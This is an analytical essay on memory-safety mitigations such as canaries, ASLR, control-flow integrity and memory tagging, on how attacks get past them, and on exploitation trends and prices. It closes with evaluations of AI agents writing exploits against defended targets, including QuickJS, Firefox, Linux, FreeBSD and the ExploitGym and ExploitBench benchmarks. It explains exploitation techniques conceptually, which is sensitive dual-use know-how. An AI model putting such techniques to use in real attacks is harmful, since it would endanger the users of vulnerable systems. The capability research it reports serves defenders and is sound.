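MySQL was an exception because it restarts after a crash with a new canary, so guessing the canary byte by byte would have failed. But a mistake in the library's pointer arithmetic let the attackers start writing at the return address without touching the canary. They also didn't have to guess the main program's address, because the developers had not compiled it as a position-independent executable. Bittau and colleagues wrote that the attack would not have worked if the developers had done so.

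Blind ROP therefore fails against a server that randomises all its code and chooses new secrets after every crash, as Bittau and colleagues recommended. Windows came closer to this because it has no equivalent of the Unix call that copies a running process, but Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X chose new addresses for system libraries only at reboot. A load balancer, which spreads requests over several machines, can also stop the attack by sending the guesses to servers with different secrets.

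These crashes are easy to notice because nginx logs each one. But Bittau and colleagues argued that an attacker who finishes in a minute may have achieved their goal before anyone looks. Even grsecurity's 30-second pause might not be enough for a small site. With knowledge of the source code, Bittau's team reduced the nginx attack to under 1,000 requests, which would take about eight hours with the pause and so could be done overnight.

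### Control-flow integrity and attacks within its rules

ROP makes the processor jump to places the programmer never meant as targets, and control-flow integrity (CFI) is designed to catch such jumps. *SoK: Runtime Integrity* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes how CFI works. Before the program runs, a tool builds a graph of the jumps, calls and returns that the program's design allows. As the program runs, added checks compare the target of each indirect jump with the graph. The target of an indirect jump comes from memory or a register, where an attacker may have changed it.

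Nobody knows how to compute an exact control-flow graph for a complex program, so practical versions of control-flow integrity allow some jumps that the program would never make. The versions with the least overhead sort all targets into a few groups and accept any target from the right group. *Control jujutsu* (2015) reports that earlier research had shown this grouping to be ineffective, and then attacks the finer-grained version.

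Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015), in *Control-Flow Bending*, looked for attacks that would work even against the best possible version of control-flow integrity, which limits a program's jumps to the strictest fixed graph that doesn't break it. If two functions both call a third, the graph must allow the third to return to either caller. An attacker can then have one caller make the call and send the return to the other. The graph allows each jump, although the program would never make them in that order.

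A shadow stack closes this gap by keeping a protected second copy of each return address, so a function can return only to where the current call came from. Carlini and colleagues found that adding one stopped the attacker from running arbitrary code in three of six cases. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to use the two defences together. An attacker who faces both can't build an ordinary ROP chain out of returns and must rely on the calls and jumps that the graph allows.

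Attackers can also change only data, without redirecting any jumps. *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks with Existing and Potential Defense Approaches*, by Cheng, Ahmed and colleagues, gives the example of an SSH server where a bug in the packet-reading code lets an attacker change the variable that records whether a remote user has logged in. The server then starts a session without receiving a correct password. CFI doesn't detect the attack because the program follows the same path as it would after a genuine login.

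Data-oriented programming, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a much more elaborate attack of this kind. It uses small operations the program already performs, such as copying a value or adding two numbers. The attacker finds a loop that contains some of these operations and repeatedly corrupts the variables they work on, so that each pass does one step of the attacker's computation. In principle this allows any computation, as ROP does, but every jump stays on the graph. Cheng and colleagues reproduced a data-oriented programming attack on the file server ProFTPD. They also describe a simpler attack on nginx, without such a loop, in which the attacker built a false set of encryption settings in the server's memory over as many as 16 connections.

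These attacks take a lot of work. The attacker must find variables that matter to the program's security, and usually their addresses too, which is a reason to keep ASLR even where CFI is in place. The known tools automate only parts of the job. One assumes that the attacker can already write anywhere in memory, and another assumes that the useful operations can be joined in any order. Cheng and colleagues say that many attackers have moved to data-oriented attacks as other routes have become harder, but the examples they cite are research papers, so the shift may be mostly among researchers.

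### Leaks from the processor

In all these attacks, the attacker got information from the program's memory or crashes. A processor can also reveal secrets through timing, even if the program has no bug that leaks them.

Gras, Razavi and colleagues demonstrated this for ASLR in *ASLR on the Line* (2017), with an attack called AnC. Whenever a program uses an address, the processor looks up the corresponding physical memory in a set of tables, and the address determines which table entries it reads. These entries share a cache, a small fast memory, with ordinary data. A script on a web page can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache the lookup used, and from that the hidden bits of the address. ASLR's designers had not expected the hardware to leak addresses this way. The attacker still needs a memory-corruption bug to use the address, and ASLR still hinders anyone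 who can't run code on the target's processor.

Pointer authentication adds a short signature to the unused upper bits of a 64-bit pointer. Before using the pointer, the program has the processor check the signature against a secret key. An attacker who overwrites the pointer has to guess the signature, and a wrong guess normally leads to a crash. In *PACMAN* (2022), Ravichandran, Na and colleagues found a way to guess without causing a crash and tested it on Apple's M1 processor.

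Modern processors save time through speculative execution, which means running instructions before they know whether the program will need them and discarding the results if it doesn't. PACMAN tests guesses at a pointer's signature in instructions that the processor will discard. A wrong guess has no visible effect, while a right one leads to a memory access that leaves a trace in the processor's internal caches. The attacker can therefore try every possible signature without causing a crash, then use the right one. The attacker still needs a memory-corruption bug and suitable code in the target. Without a side channel like this, pointer authentication still makes an attacker risk a crash with each guess.

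With PACMAN, wrong guesses are no longer noisy, so the number of possible values affects only how long the search takes.

### Memory tagging

Memory tagging catches some bad accesses before an attacker can exploit them. In Arm's version, each 16-byte block of memory has a 4-bit tag, and a pointer to that block carries the same tag in its unused upper bits. The processor compares the tags whenever the program uses the pointer and can stop the program if they differ. This stops an attack at step 2 of the six-step model of Szekeres and colleagues, although the bug remains in the code.

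Four bits allow 16 tags. If a stray pointer and the memory it reaches have unrelated random tags, the tags match by chance one time in 16, and the access goes unnoticed. An attack that needs two independent wrong accesses succeeds once in 256 attempts. An attacker who tried a one-access attack on each of a million phones could expect it to succeed on 62,500 and crash a program on the other 937,500. Against 16-bit ASLR, the attacker could expect about 15 successes.

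The system can do better than chance in common cases by giving neighbouring objects different tags, so that an overflow from one into the next always fails the check. It can also change the tag when the program frees memory, which catches old pointers until that memory gets the same tag again. An overflow from one field to another inside the same object passes the check, because both fields have the same tag.

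With so few tags, the defence depends on wrong guesses crashing the program. Kim, Park and colleagues showed in *TikTag* (2024) that speculative execution can reveal tags, just as it can reveal pointer signatures. On a Google Pixel 8, they could learn the tag of a chosen address in under four seconds with more than 95% success. Attackers who know the tag can wait until it matches their pointer's tag or put it into a forged pointer. Tagging would still catch accidental errors and attackers who have no such leak.

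Apple announced its own version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, in September 2025 with the iPhone 17. It combines tags with memory allocators that keep different types of data apart, and it checks each access immediately. Some other systems report a mismatch only later, which gives an attacker time to act. Apple also added measures to keep the tags secret, including from speculative-execution attacks.

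Apple's attack researchers tested the design against real exploit chains from earlier years, each a series of exploits that together take over a device. According to the company, the design broke these chains at so many steps that the team could not repair them by substituting other bugs. Apple acknowledged that a few kinds of bug could survive, such as an overflow inside a single allocation.

This is a better test than rerunning old exploits, because the team tried to adapt them. However, Apple chose both the exploit chains and the testers, and the original attackers wrote those chains for phones without this defence. An attacker starting afresh would look for bugs that tagging doesn't catch.

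### Repeating an attack elsewhere

A published attack may need considerable work before it succeeds on another machine. Zsolt Imre's *Blind Return Oriented Programming* (2015), a post for the security company NCC Group, describes his attempt to reproduce the attacks on nginx and MySQL with Braille. The tool failed on both. After small changes Imre could still read each server's stack, but in his copies compiled on Ubuntu, the return address was not where the original paper had led him to expect it. He accepted that the tool had worked for its creators.

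One failed attempt doesn't refute the attack, but it makes the reported minutes less informative about the attacker's total effort. The measured times begin once the attacker has a bug and a finished tool, so they leave out the search for a new bug and the weeks or months of work that may go into an exploit. Shacham and colleagues planted their bug in Apache, and Bittau and colleagues used two known bugs and a toy server.

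Bittau and colleagues wanted to test real services that they knew nothing about, but could not legally do so. Their targets therefore had no administrator watching the logs, a defence that Solar Designer and Spengler were relying on. The laboratory attacks show that each of these defences can fail under stated conditions. Estimating how often real targets meet those conditions, and what it costs an attacker to exploit them, requires records of actual attacks and the prices people pay for exploits.

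## Attacks in the field and the price of an exploit

### Worms that needed one bug

In the early 2000s, a single bug could give an attacker control of a great many Windows machines. The Code Red worm spread in July 2001 through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server. Slammer used an overflow in Microsoft's database server in January 2003, and Blaster followed in August 2003 with an overflow in a Windows service that lets programs on different machines call each other. These services usually ran with high privileges, so an attacker who took one over also controlled the machine. The worm writers didn't have to find the bugs themselves, because Microsoft had already published a patch in all three cases and many owners had not installed it.

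Worm authors could also count on fixed addresses. Blaster could not detect whether its target ran Windows 2000 or Windows XP, so it picked one of two hard-coded return addresses, and a wrong pick crashed the service. That is about one bit of uncertainty, compared with 16 under the early Linux version of ASLR. The number of machines infected by Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. If Slammer had needed to guess 16 bits and made one guess at each machine it reached, the number would have doubled about every six and a half days, leaving people some time to install a patch. Repeated guessing would have been much faster against services that restart after a crash.

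Microsoft responded in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which brought non-executable memory to Windows and turned on the built-in firewall by default. Van der Veen and colleagues describe how the update also put secret values, similar to canaries, into the heap and checked the heap's internal records before changing them. Working exploits against these protections soon appeared.

Worms like Nimda and Sasser nevertheless became rare. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reports a 2019 talk in which Matt Miller, an engineer at Microsoft's Security Response Center, credited their decline to the firewall, non-executable memory, ASLR and, more recently, sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach on the machine.

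The firewall probably accounts for much of the decline in worms that attacked desktop computers. It blocks connections that the machine did not initiate, so Blaster's input would never have reached the vulnerable service, however well Windows protected that service's memory. Code Red and Slammer mainly attacked servers, which a service pack for Windows XP did not cover. The decline of worms after 2004 is therefore weak evidence about canaries and non-executable memory.

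### Three bugs for one phone

Attackers who want full control of a modern phone usually need several bugs, which they combine into an exploit chain. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, describe one such chain against Android. (A zero-day is a bug that attackers exploit before its maker has released a patch.) The chain had three parts:

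1. A bug in Chrome's renderer, the process that handles the content of web pages. Chrome runs this process in a sandbox, so an attacker who controls it still cannot get at the rest of the phone.
2. An out-of-bounds write in the software library for Mali graphics chips. Chrome had not properly checked a sequence of drawing commands, and the attacker used these commands to get out of the sandbox.
3. A bug in the timers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the phone.

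Blaster's author needed only one bug to get comparable control of a PC. But most of the difference in the number of bugs comes from the sandbox and the separation between programs and the kernel. ASLR and canaries make each stage harder to write, but they often don't add a bug to the chain, because one bug can also leak the secret values they depend on.

The sandbox also made the attack less portable. All the browser sandbox escapes from 2025 that Charrier and colleagues examined attacked some part of the operating system or the hardware underneath, and none worked against the browser's sandbox in general. An exploit for the Mali library is useless against a phone with a different graphics chip, so an attacker who wants to reach any Android phone has to prepare several versions. Another chain in the same review combined a bug in the library for Qualcomm's Adreno chips with different renderer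 and kernel bugs.

One bug can still be enough where these defences are missing. Between July 2024 and February 2025, people uploaded several suspicious image files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. The files targeted Quram, an image library on Samsung phones, and their names indicated that some had arrived over WhatsApp. Once the phone had saved such an image, a Samsung service that scans pictures would open it. The image triggered an out-of-bounds write, and the attacker's code ran inside that service.

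The service had no sandbox of its own. Samsung had compiled the library without control-flow integrity, and the heap's built-in hardening did not work as intended. Only ASLR took some effort to bypass, which the attackers did by using the same bug to corrupt the recorded size of the image. They got less than full control of the phone, but they could read every photo and video on it, which is enough for spying. Google has not confirmed that anyone used this bug before Samsung patched it, though two confirmed zero-days of 2025 could be exploited under the same conditions.

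The Samsung case is a reason not to assume that an exploit typically needs a chain of three bugs. Charrier and colleagues report that attacks on phones changed in two ways: some attackers chained more bugs to reach well-protected components, while others settled for the access they could get from a single application or service.

### How many of Microsoft's bugs attackers exploited

Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* covers severe bugs that let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. Attackers exploited 70 of these bugs in 2010 and only 20 in 2013. Microsoft thought that mitigations such as ASLR and non-executable memory were a likely reason for the drop, because they made reliable exploits much harder and more expensive to develop.

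The same data divide the bugs by when the first known exploit appeared:

| First known exploit | 2010 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch (zero-day) | 17 | 13 | −24% |
| Within 30 days after the patch | 42 | 6 | −86% |
| Later | 11 | 1 | −91% |
| Total | 70 | 20 | −71% |

(Microsoft gives no zero-day count for 2010. The 17 is what remains when the other two groups are subtracted from the total.)

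The yearly count of exploited bugs fell by 50. Bugs first exploited after the patch accounted for 46 of that drop, and zero-days hardly fell. ASLR hinders attackers whether or not a patch exists, while automatic updates reduce the usefulness only of exploits first used after the patch. If mitigations had made exploitation harder for all attackers equally and nothing else had changed, zero-days should have fallen about as much as the rest.

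Microsoft named faster updates as another cause, along with changes in who was using exploits and why. The table fits that explanation well, but it also fits the idea that mitigations stopped less skilled attackers, who worked from published patches, but not the better-funded groups that found their own bugs. Both explanations could be true, and the counts aren't enough to distinguish them.

The timing also complicates the claim that mitigations reduced exploitation. According to PortSwigger, the number of Microsoft bugs that attackers exploited peaked in 2010, six years after Service Pack 2 and three years after Windows Vista introduced ASLR. Slow adoption could explain the delay, since a new defence doesn't protect people who still run the old system.

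The decline continued after 2013. BornCity's *Microsoft analysis*, a summary of Miller's slides, says that in the years before 2019, attackers exploited only 2–3% of Microsoft's bugs within 30 days of the patch. The percentage fell partly because Microsoft was fixing more bugs each year, but the number of exploited bugs also fell.

Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reports that memory-safety bugs had made up almost the same proportion of its recorded vulnerabilities for over a decade, and Miller put that proportion at around 70%. Since the total was rising, Microsoft must have been patching more memory-safety bugs each year while attackers exploited fewer of its bugs overall. Safer code therefore does not explain the fall in exploitation. Effective mitigations could explain it, but so could faster updates.

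Another of Miller's statistics comes closer to isolating the effect of mitigations, because it compares versions of Windows in the same years. ZDNet reported that only around 40% of the Windows zero-days attackers used from 2015 onwards worked against the latest version, and that Microsoft's added mitigations caused most of the failures. Demand for exploits, the attackers' skills and the chance of detection were presumably similar for the older and latest versions.

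It still overstates the protection, because an attacker whose target runs an old version of Windows has no reason to make the exploit work on the new one, just as nobody wrote the 1998 exploits with StackGuard in mind. Some of the attackers behind the 60% of exploits that failed might have succeeded with a few more weeks of work. Even so, they would have had to do that work, and in the meantime people with up-to-date machines were safe from those exploits.

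### Published exploits and zero-days

Van der Veen and colleagues found a different trend when they looked beyond Microsoft. They compared 15 years of reports in CVE, the standard public list of vulnerabilities, with the exploits in ExploitDB, a public collection. Reports of memory errors rose almost linearly from 1998 to 2007 and then fell. Exploits for memory errors rose steadily from 2003 and kept rising after the reports began to fall.

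They doubted that mitigations had caused the fall in reports, because the list records bugs whether or not anyone can exploit them. They suggested instead that developers were writing better code and checking it with automatic tools, and that people who found bugs were increasingly selling them privately. A company that pays for a bug may ask the finder to keep quiet, and a criminal who finds one has no reason to report it.

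The rising count of exploits shows that skilled people could still write exploits for memory errors a decade after the first mitigations. It doesn't contradict Microsoft's falling numbers, because an exploit may never be used in an attack. Someone can publish one as a demonstration, for a program hardly anyone uses.

Exploit kits, which are ready-made collections of exploits for infecting large numbers of computers, are better evidence of what criminals were using. In the eight kits that van der Veen and colleagues examined, mostly from 2010 to 2012, 66 of 104 exploits (63%) used memory errors. Even recently updated kits contained exploits for bugs dating back to 2006. Criminals could evidently still profit from memory errors, but partly by attacking people who had not updated their software for years.

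Google has the longest-running comparable figures on recent attacks. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives the previous edition's counts, which were 75 for 2024, 98 for 2023 and 63 for 2022. Google revises its counts as it learns of more attacks, so the 90 for 2025 will probably rise a little.

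These totals have stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, but that doesn't prove that mitigations have achieved nothing, because the totals are counts of bugs, not attacks. A chain of three bugs adds three to the total. If a new defence forced attackers to use three bugs where one had been enough, and they carried out half as many attacks, the count would rise by half. Charrier and colleagues attribute the rise in phone operating system zero-days, from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly to longer chains. They also mention that researchers recovered more complete chains than before, where they might earlier have found only one of the bugs.

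The mix of products that attackers target has changed more than the total number of zero-days. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022, and Charrier and colleagues think this suggests browser hardening is working. Google also links a fall in attacks on Chrome to MiraclePtr, a mitigation for bugs that use freed memory. It says MiraclePtr covered 57% of these bugs in Chrome's privileged processes. Google makes Chrome, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Charrier and colleagues also offer a competing explanation, which is that attackers have become better at hiding, so investigators may be missing more of the attacks on browsers.

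Meanwhile, products that businesses use made up a record 48% of the total. About half of those were security and networking products such as firewalls, and many of the bugs were not memory bugs. In a command injection, for example, the product passes an attacker's text to a command shell, which runs it. Canaries and ASLR don't stop such an attack, and the exploits tend to be simple and reliable.

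Memory corruption accounted for roughly 35% of zero-days in 2025, or about 32 bugs. In October 2024, Google had estimated that memory-safety bugs made up 75% of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day exploits. These figures can't be used to measure a change in the share, because the earlier one came from an internal analysis that may have covered different products and sorted bugs differently. Some decline would be unsurprising with fewer attacks on browsers and more on business products.

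All of these counts also leave out undiscovered attacks. Charrier and colleagues say that their count of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of company networks is probably too low, since most such devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intrusions. Defences can also distort the counts. A defence that makes failed attacks cause noticeable crashes helps investigators find more of them, which raises the count. If a defence drives out careless attackers but not careful ones, the count falls further than the number of attacks, because the remaining attackers are harder to detect.

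### The work that goes into an exploit

The best evidence on labour comes from a supplier's own records. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a private group of exploit developers it calls BUSBY.

The developers took a median of 22 days to turn a usable bug into a working exploit. They finished almost a third of the exploits within a week and 71% within a month, but 10% took more than 90 days and the slowest took 955. A government or a company can easily afford three weeks of skilled work. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

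The 22 days don't include the time spent finding a bug worth exploiting. The researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed estimated that anywhere from under 1% to half of crashes or bugs turn out to be useful. The figure also leaves out the test equipment developers need and the work of checking and repairing exploits when new versions of the software come out.

A more serious problem for judging mitigations is that the data set contains only finished exploits. If ASLR made a bug impossible to exploit, the developers would have put it aside, and it would not appear among the development times. A mitigation could therefore stop half of all attempts without changing the median. A single median for all 14 years also cannot show whether an exploit took longer to write in 2015 than in 2003. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also says that the data set is small and may not be typical.

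Ablon and Bogart describe mitigations changing which bugs exploit developers chose. Kernel bugs used to be easier to exploit than bugs in ordinary programs. They lost that advantage after companies added mitigations to their operating systems, in Windows around 2007 or 2008 by some estimates and in Linux around 2010, and the developers moved to other bugs. Moving took some effort, but the extra effort a mitigation forces on attackers depends on how much harder the next-easiest bug is to exploit, and it may be much less than the effort of defeating the mitigation.

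The exploits also lasted a long time. On average, an outsider discovered and disclosed the underlying bug 6.9 years after the developers had found it, although a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. By the end of the 14 years, outsiders had found only about 40% of the bugs. If other suppliers' exploits last as long, Google's yearly counts must omit many that are in use.

### What buyers offer

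Prices might be a better measure of the attacker's costs, since they include the search for the bug and any work on mitigations. Software companies publish the rewards they offer for reported bugs. Apple's highest reward was $200,000 when it opened its programme in 2016, $1 million from 2019 and $2 million from late 2025, with bonuses that could take a payment above $5 million. Google began offering up to $1 million in 2019 for an exploit against the security chip in its Pixel phones, and in 2024 it raised its highest reward for a Chrome bug to $250,000.

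Apple's maximum rose tenfold in nine years, but the $200,000 was for a flaw in the software that starts the phone, while the larger sums were for complete attacks that take control of it. Apple also sets the amounts itself, and may raise them because such exploits have become rarer, because it wants to outbid other buyers, or because a generous programme is good publicity.

Brokers, who buy exploits and sell them to governments, also publish offers. Zerodium advertised up to $1.5 million for an iPhone attack in 2016 and up to $2 million in 2019. These figures may overstate real prices, because a high maximum attracts sellers and a broker doesn't have to show that it has ever paid it. Real prices could also be higher. One firm told Ablon and Bogart that its prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list, though it had its own reasons to quote high prices.

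Even a reliable series of exploit prices would not measure the effect of mitigations. According to Ablon and Bogart, buyers pay mostly for scarcity and the value of the access, not for labour. If more governments want to read the messages on a phone, the price of an exploit rises even if the phone's defences stay the same.

If a competent programmer could write an iPhone exploit in three weeks and sell it for a million dollars, many more people would do so, and the price would fall towards the cost of the work. Prices that stay high for years suggest that few people can write these exploits or that few usable bugs are left. Mitigations probably contribute to both. But the market's secrecy also keeps prices high, since a newcomer with a working exploit may not know any buyers or have their trust.

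### Who stopped and who continued

*Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) describes a 20-year shift from easily exploited stack overflows to complex, expensive exploit chains. This shift was especially hard on people who wrote mass worms. If a working chain costs $1 million, an intelligence agency that uses it quietly against 200 people pays $5,000 per target and may be able to keep using it for years. A worm reveals its exploit within hours, and updates then fix the bug on most machines. Early worm writers also had no obvious way to make money from their worms, so even a few weeks of skilled, unpaid work might have deterred them.

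They could still use exploits that somebody else had paid to develop. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread around the world using an exploit that had leaked a month earlier and is widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. This saved the worm's makers most of the cost of development. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but the owners of the infected machines had not updated them.

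Criminals who wanted to infect many computers for profit had cheaper methods. eWeek's *Zero-Days Account for Less Than 1 Percent of Attacks* reports Microsoft's 2011 finding that 44.8% of malware spread by getting the user to do something, such as opening a file. Another 26% abused Auto-Run, a Windows feature that starts programs automatically. In his 2019 talk, Miller said that criminals had come to rely more on phishing, fake technical support and malicious macros in documents. Mitigations may have pushed some of them toward these methods, but tricking people was already the more common method in 2011, when exploitation was near its peak.

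By 2018, the attackers who still used zero-days against Microsoft's products were mostly spies. MacSurfer's *Microsoft*, another report of Miller's talk, says that 90% of that year's zero-days were used in targeted attacks, and that the other 10% came from people experimenting with demonstration code. This is consistent with zero-days having become too expensive for mass attackers, but faster updates would also have made them less attractive to anyone who needed months to infect enough machines.

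States and the companies that sell spyware to them continued their attacks. In 2025, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. It attributed at least ten that year to groups linked to China, compared with five in 2024 and twelve in 2023. The growth of the vendors also means that a government that could never have built an exploit chain can buy access to one, because the vendor spreads the cost of development over all its customers.

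Criminals still use some zero-days. Google attributed nine to financially motivated groups in 2025, almost as many as the ten in 2023. One group used bugs in Oracle's business software against many companies weeks before a patch was available, then emailed the companies' executives to demand money. Another spread malware through a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR. Neither attack involved memory corruption, so neither group had to bypass ASLR, canaries or a non-executable stack.

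Attackers who need memory corruption still depend on the few people who can write the exploits. Charrier and colleagues expect that to change as attackers use AI to find bugs and develop exploits faster.

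## Tests of AI systems that write exploits

Mitigations hinder attackers largely by making exploits take more skilled labour to write. If a language model can do in an afternoon what typically took the developers in the RAND study about three weeks, defences that depend on that labour being scarce become weaker. In the first half of 2026, several groups measured how well models could write exploits, and some tested them with mitigations both off and on.

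### One bug behind successive defences

For *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) built agents on two language models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to write exploits for QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. An agent is a program that lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. One of Heelan's agents had found a new memory-corruption bug in QuickJS, so the models had no published exploit to copy.

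Heelan set six scenarios that differed in their mitigations, in what the exploit could assume and in its goal, such as starting a shell, writing a file or connecting to the attacker's server. In some scenarios, the agent could not assume anything about the state of the heap. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour.

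Each agent had ten runs, with a limit of 30 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per run. With Opus 4.5, a run that reached the limit cost about $30, so ten runs cost at most about $300.

The hardest scenario protected QuickJS with most of the mitigations developed since 1997, including ASLR, non-executable memory, fine-grained control-flow integrity and a hardware shadow stack. A sandbox stopped the program from starting a shell, and Heelan had removed all the functions that QuickJS normally uses to access files or the operating system. The exploit had to write a given text to a given file. GPT-5.2 did this by chaining seven calls to existing library functions in a way that the shadow stack didn't cover. The run took just over three hours and used 50 million tokens. It cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents that Heelan was running in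 parallel.

Heelan pointed out that QuickJS is an easier target than a browser. The JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox have about ten times as much code and are at least ten times as complex, so his results suggest, but don't prove, that models will be able to exploit those too. He also stressed that the agents had not found a general way to break any mitigation. They used known gaps in how real systems apply them, as human exploit developers usually do. This distinction matters to researchers who design mitigations, but it is little help to someone whose system has the same gaps.

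Heelan thought exploit writing was ideal to automate because an agent can search for a solution on its own copy of the target and run a simple test to see whether the exploit works. Failed attempts crash only that copy, so nobody else notices them. He thought his experiment provided much less evidence about automating movement through a defended network, where one wrong action can alert the defender and end the operation.

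### Firefox without its sandbox

Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. In the company's technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with the earlier Opus 4.6 on bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in 29 further attempts.

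According to Anthropic's system card, its report on the model's test results, the model received crashes in 50 categories, had five attempts at each, and succeeded in 72% of the 250 attempts. It attacked the JavaScript engine inside a test program that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages. Anthropic left out the browser's process sandbox and its other layered defences. The 181 exploits therefore correspond only to the first of the three stages in the Android chain of 2025.

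Almost all of the 181 successful attempts used the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different crash. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's online summary of the card's charts. In all, Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 only one. That is still a large improvement, but much of it comes from reliably exploiting two favourable bugs.

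Carlini and colleagues also report exploits against complete browsers with their defences on, including one that chained four bugs and escaped both the browser's and the operating system's sandbox. Because the bugs were still unpatched, they withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of their reports, which will later let anyone check that Anthropic had the documents in April. Until then, outsiders can't judge how much help the model had. In one case, the researchers worked with it to extend a browser exploit to the kernel. Outside testers who tried an early version of Mythos Preview against a properly configured, fully patched sandbox reported that it found no new way out.

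### Linux from inside and outside

The Linux kernel stopped Mythos Preview in one setting but not in another. Carlini and colleagues had the model look for bugs that let an attacker write outside the proper memory. It found several, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans of the code it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit. The researchers credit the kernel's layered defences.

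The model did much better when it had an ordinary user account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it chained two, three or sometimes four bugs to gain full control. One bug might reveal where the kernel was in memory, and another might let the model change data there. An attacker with an account can run programs and make repeated requests to the kernel, which gives them far more chances to find a leak than someone who can only send packets.

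The researchers also tested the model on bugs that Linux developers had already fixed. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable from a list of 100 published in 2024 and 2025, and more than half of its attempts to write an exploit succeeded. Carlini and colleagues describe two of the exploits in detail, one of which took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Both need a permission that most hardened machines don't give to ordinary users. In a few cases the model referred to published instructions for the bug it was working on, so its success rate on old bugs may overstate what it can do with new ones.

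### A canary that the compiler never inserted

FreeBSD, another Unix-like operating system, had contained a stack overflow in its network file server for 17 years. Mythos Preview found the bug and wrote an exploit for it with no human help after the first request. The exploit let anyone who could reach the server over the network take full control of it, even without an account.

The flaw resembles the one in the Portland State exercise. The server copied data from a network message into a buffer with 96 bytes of free space, and the only length check allowed up to 400. An attacker could therefore write 304 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting the return address. A canary should have caught this, but FreeBSD's developers built the kernel with a compiler option that adds canaries only to functions containing arrays of characters. The programmer had declared this buffer as an array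 of integers, so the compiler added no canary.

FreeBSD also loaded its kernel at a fixed address, so the attacker could reuse the kernel's own code without first leaking an address. The remaining obstacle was a value that an attacker might have had to guess among 2^32 possibilities. But the server's reply to an ordinary request contained most of the information needed to work it out, so only a few guesses were necessary.

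Someone who read only the source code might have concluded that canaries made the bug harmless, and Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have too. The case is weak evidence that AI can defeat mitigations, because the relevant ones were missing. It is better evidence that a mitigation can be standard in an operating system but absent from a function that needs it. A model that can examine every important file is likely to find such functions. An independent company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same bug with human guidance.

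### The same bugs with defences off and on

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 allow a more direct measurement. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real bugs, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each agent received a description of a bug and an input that triggered it. It then had two hours to run code that the system should have forbidden, and it proved success by retrieving a secret that only such code could read.

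The researchers first ran the tasks with the mitigations off, then repeated the successful ones with them on. For ordinary programs, the mitigations were ASLR and canaries. For V8, they were ASLR and the engine's own sandbox, which confines the damage from a corrupted object. For the kernel, they were KASLR, the kernel's version of ASLR, and restrictions on which kernel operations ordinary users can request. The table shows how many bugs four of the seven models exploited with the mitigations off and on.

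| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |

The mitigations blocked most of every model's exploits. But models that could exploit more bugs without the mitigations could still exploit a larger share of those bugs with them. Better models can do more of the extra work a mitigation requires, so a result for one model soon goes out of date. In some cases, the agents got past ASLR by overwriting only part of an address, which left few enough random bits to guess.

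The table probably exaggerates the effect of the mitigations. Each model had one attempt at each task, and a model that succeeded once by luck may fail the second time even if nothing has changed. The two-hour limit also matters, because extra computing time helps only a model that is good enough to use it. With mitigations off, Mythos Preview was still exploiting new bugs after six hours, while Opus 4.6 reached about 15 within half an hour and made almost no progress after that.

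The comparison between models also calls for some caution, because Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions and only a Claude model judged whether its exploits used the intended bug. In a check of 58 exploits against human judgments, a Claude judge made two mistakes, both times crediting an exploit that used a different bug. Errors at that rate would not change the pattern.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested AI models on 41 known bugs in V8 with every deployed mitigation on. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of them. Among eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 achieved it, on one bug and only when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these bugs.

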